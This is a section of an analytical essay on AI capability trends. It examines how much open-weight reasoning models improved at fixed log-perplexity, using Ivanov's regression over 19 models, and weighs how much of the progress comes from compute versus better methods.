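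### How much progress happens at fixed loss

Outsiders can measure the loss of open-weight models themselves. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this for the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov adjusted for differences in tokenizers, used text from after every model's training data ended, and fitted the equation

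ECI = a + b × (base model's log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

The fit was close (R² = 0.90). At fixed log-perplexity, models gained 6.9 ECI points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so the gain at fixed log-perplexity was 52% as large (interval 35% to 75%).

Ivanov measured log-perplexity on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. This only partly answers the objection that OpenAI's use of code makes its curve misleading, because OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more than the open-weight developers did.

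The 52% includes gains from more reinforcement learning compute and longer answers, as well as from better training methods, so it is not an estimate of algorithms' share. The other 48% includes gains from extra pretraining compute and better pretraining methods. If compute accounted for 58% of the improvement in loss, as in the combined growth that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2014 to 2023, pretraining compute would account for about 28% of the rise in the index. That calculation combines results from different periods and models, so it shows only how far pretraining compute's share can fall when researchers measure finished models instead of loss.

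Caution is also needed because Ivanov divides a yearly gain estimated from all 19 models by a trend based only on the best ones, and ordinary models may have improved at a different rate. Developers of open-weight models may also prepare more for benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* mentions some evidence that they do. Such preparation would raise scores at fixed log-perplexity without an equal gain in general ability. On the other hand, the three Sonnet models improved by about 16 points a year with no change in loss, more than twice Ivanov's estimate. Ivanov doesn't assume that the result applies to closed models.

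An informal estimate from 2025 also found slower algorithmic progress on loss than on practical tasks. Its starting point was Ho and colleagues' finding that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell threefold each year, but it put progress over the previous two or three years at probably somewhat less than that. For tasks such as autonomous software engineering, with a generous budget for answering, it put the yearly reduction in compute at about 4.5-fold. The suggested reason was that developers had shifted effort from lowering loss to reinforcement learning and to data that improves task performance more than prediction.

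With training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, compute's share of the combined growth would be 56% if methods improved 3-fold a year and 48% if they improved 4.5-fold. This small difference changes which cause appears larger. The 4.5 figure was a best guess, not a regression result, and it allowed for substantially higher values. It also depended on the mix of tasks, since methods had improved much faster in areas such as competitive programming.
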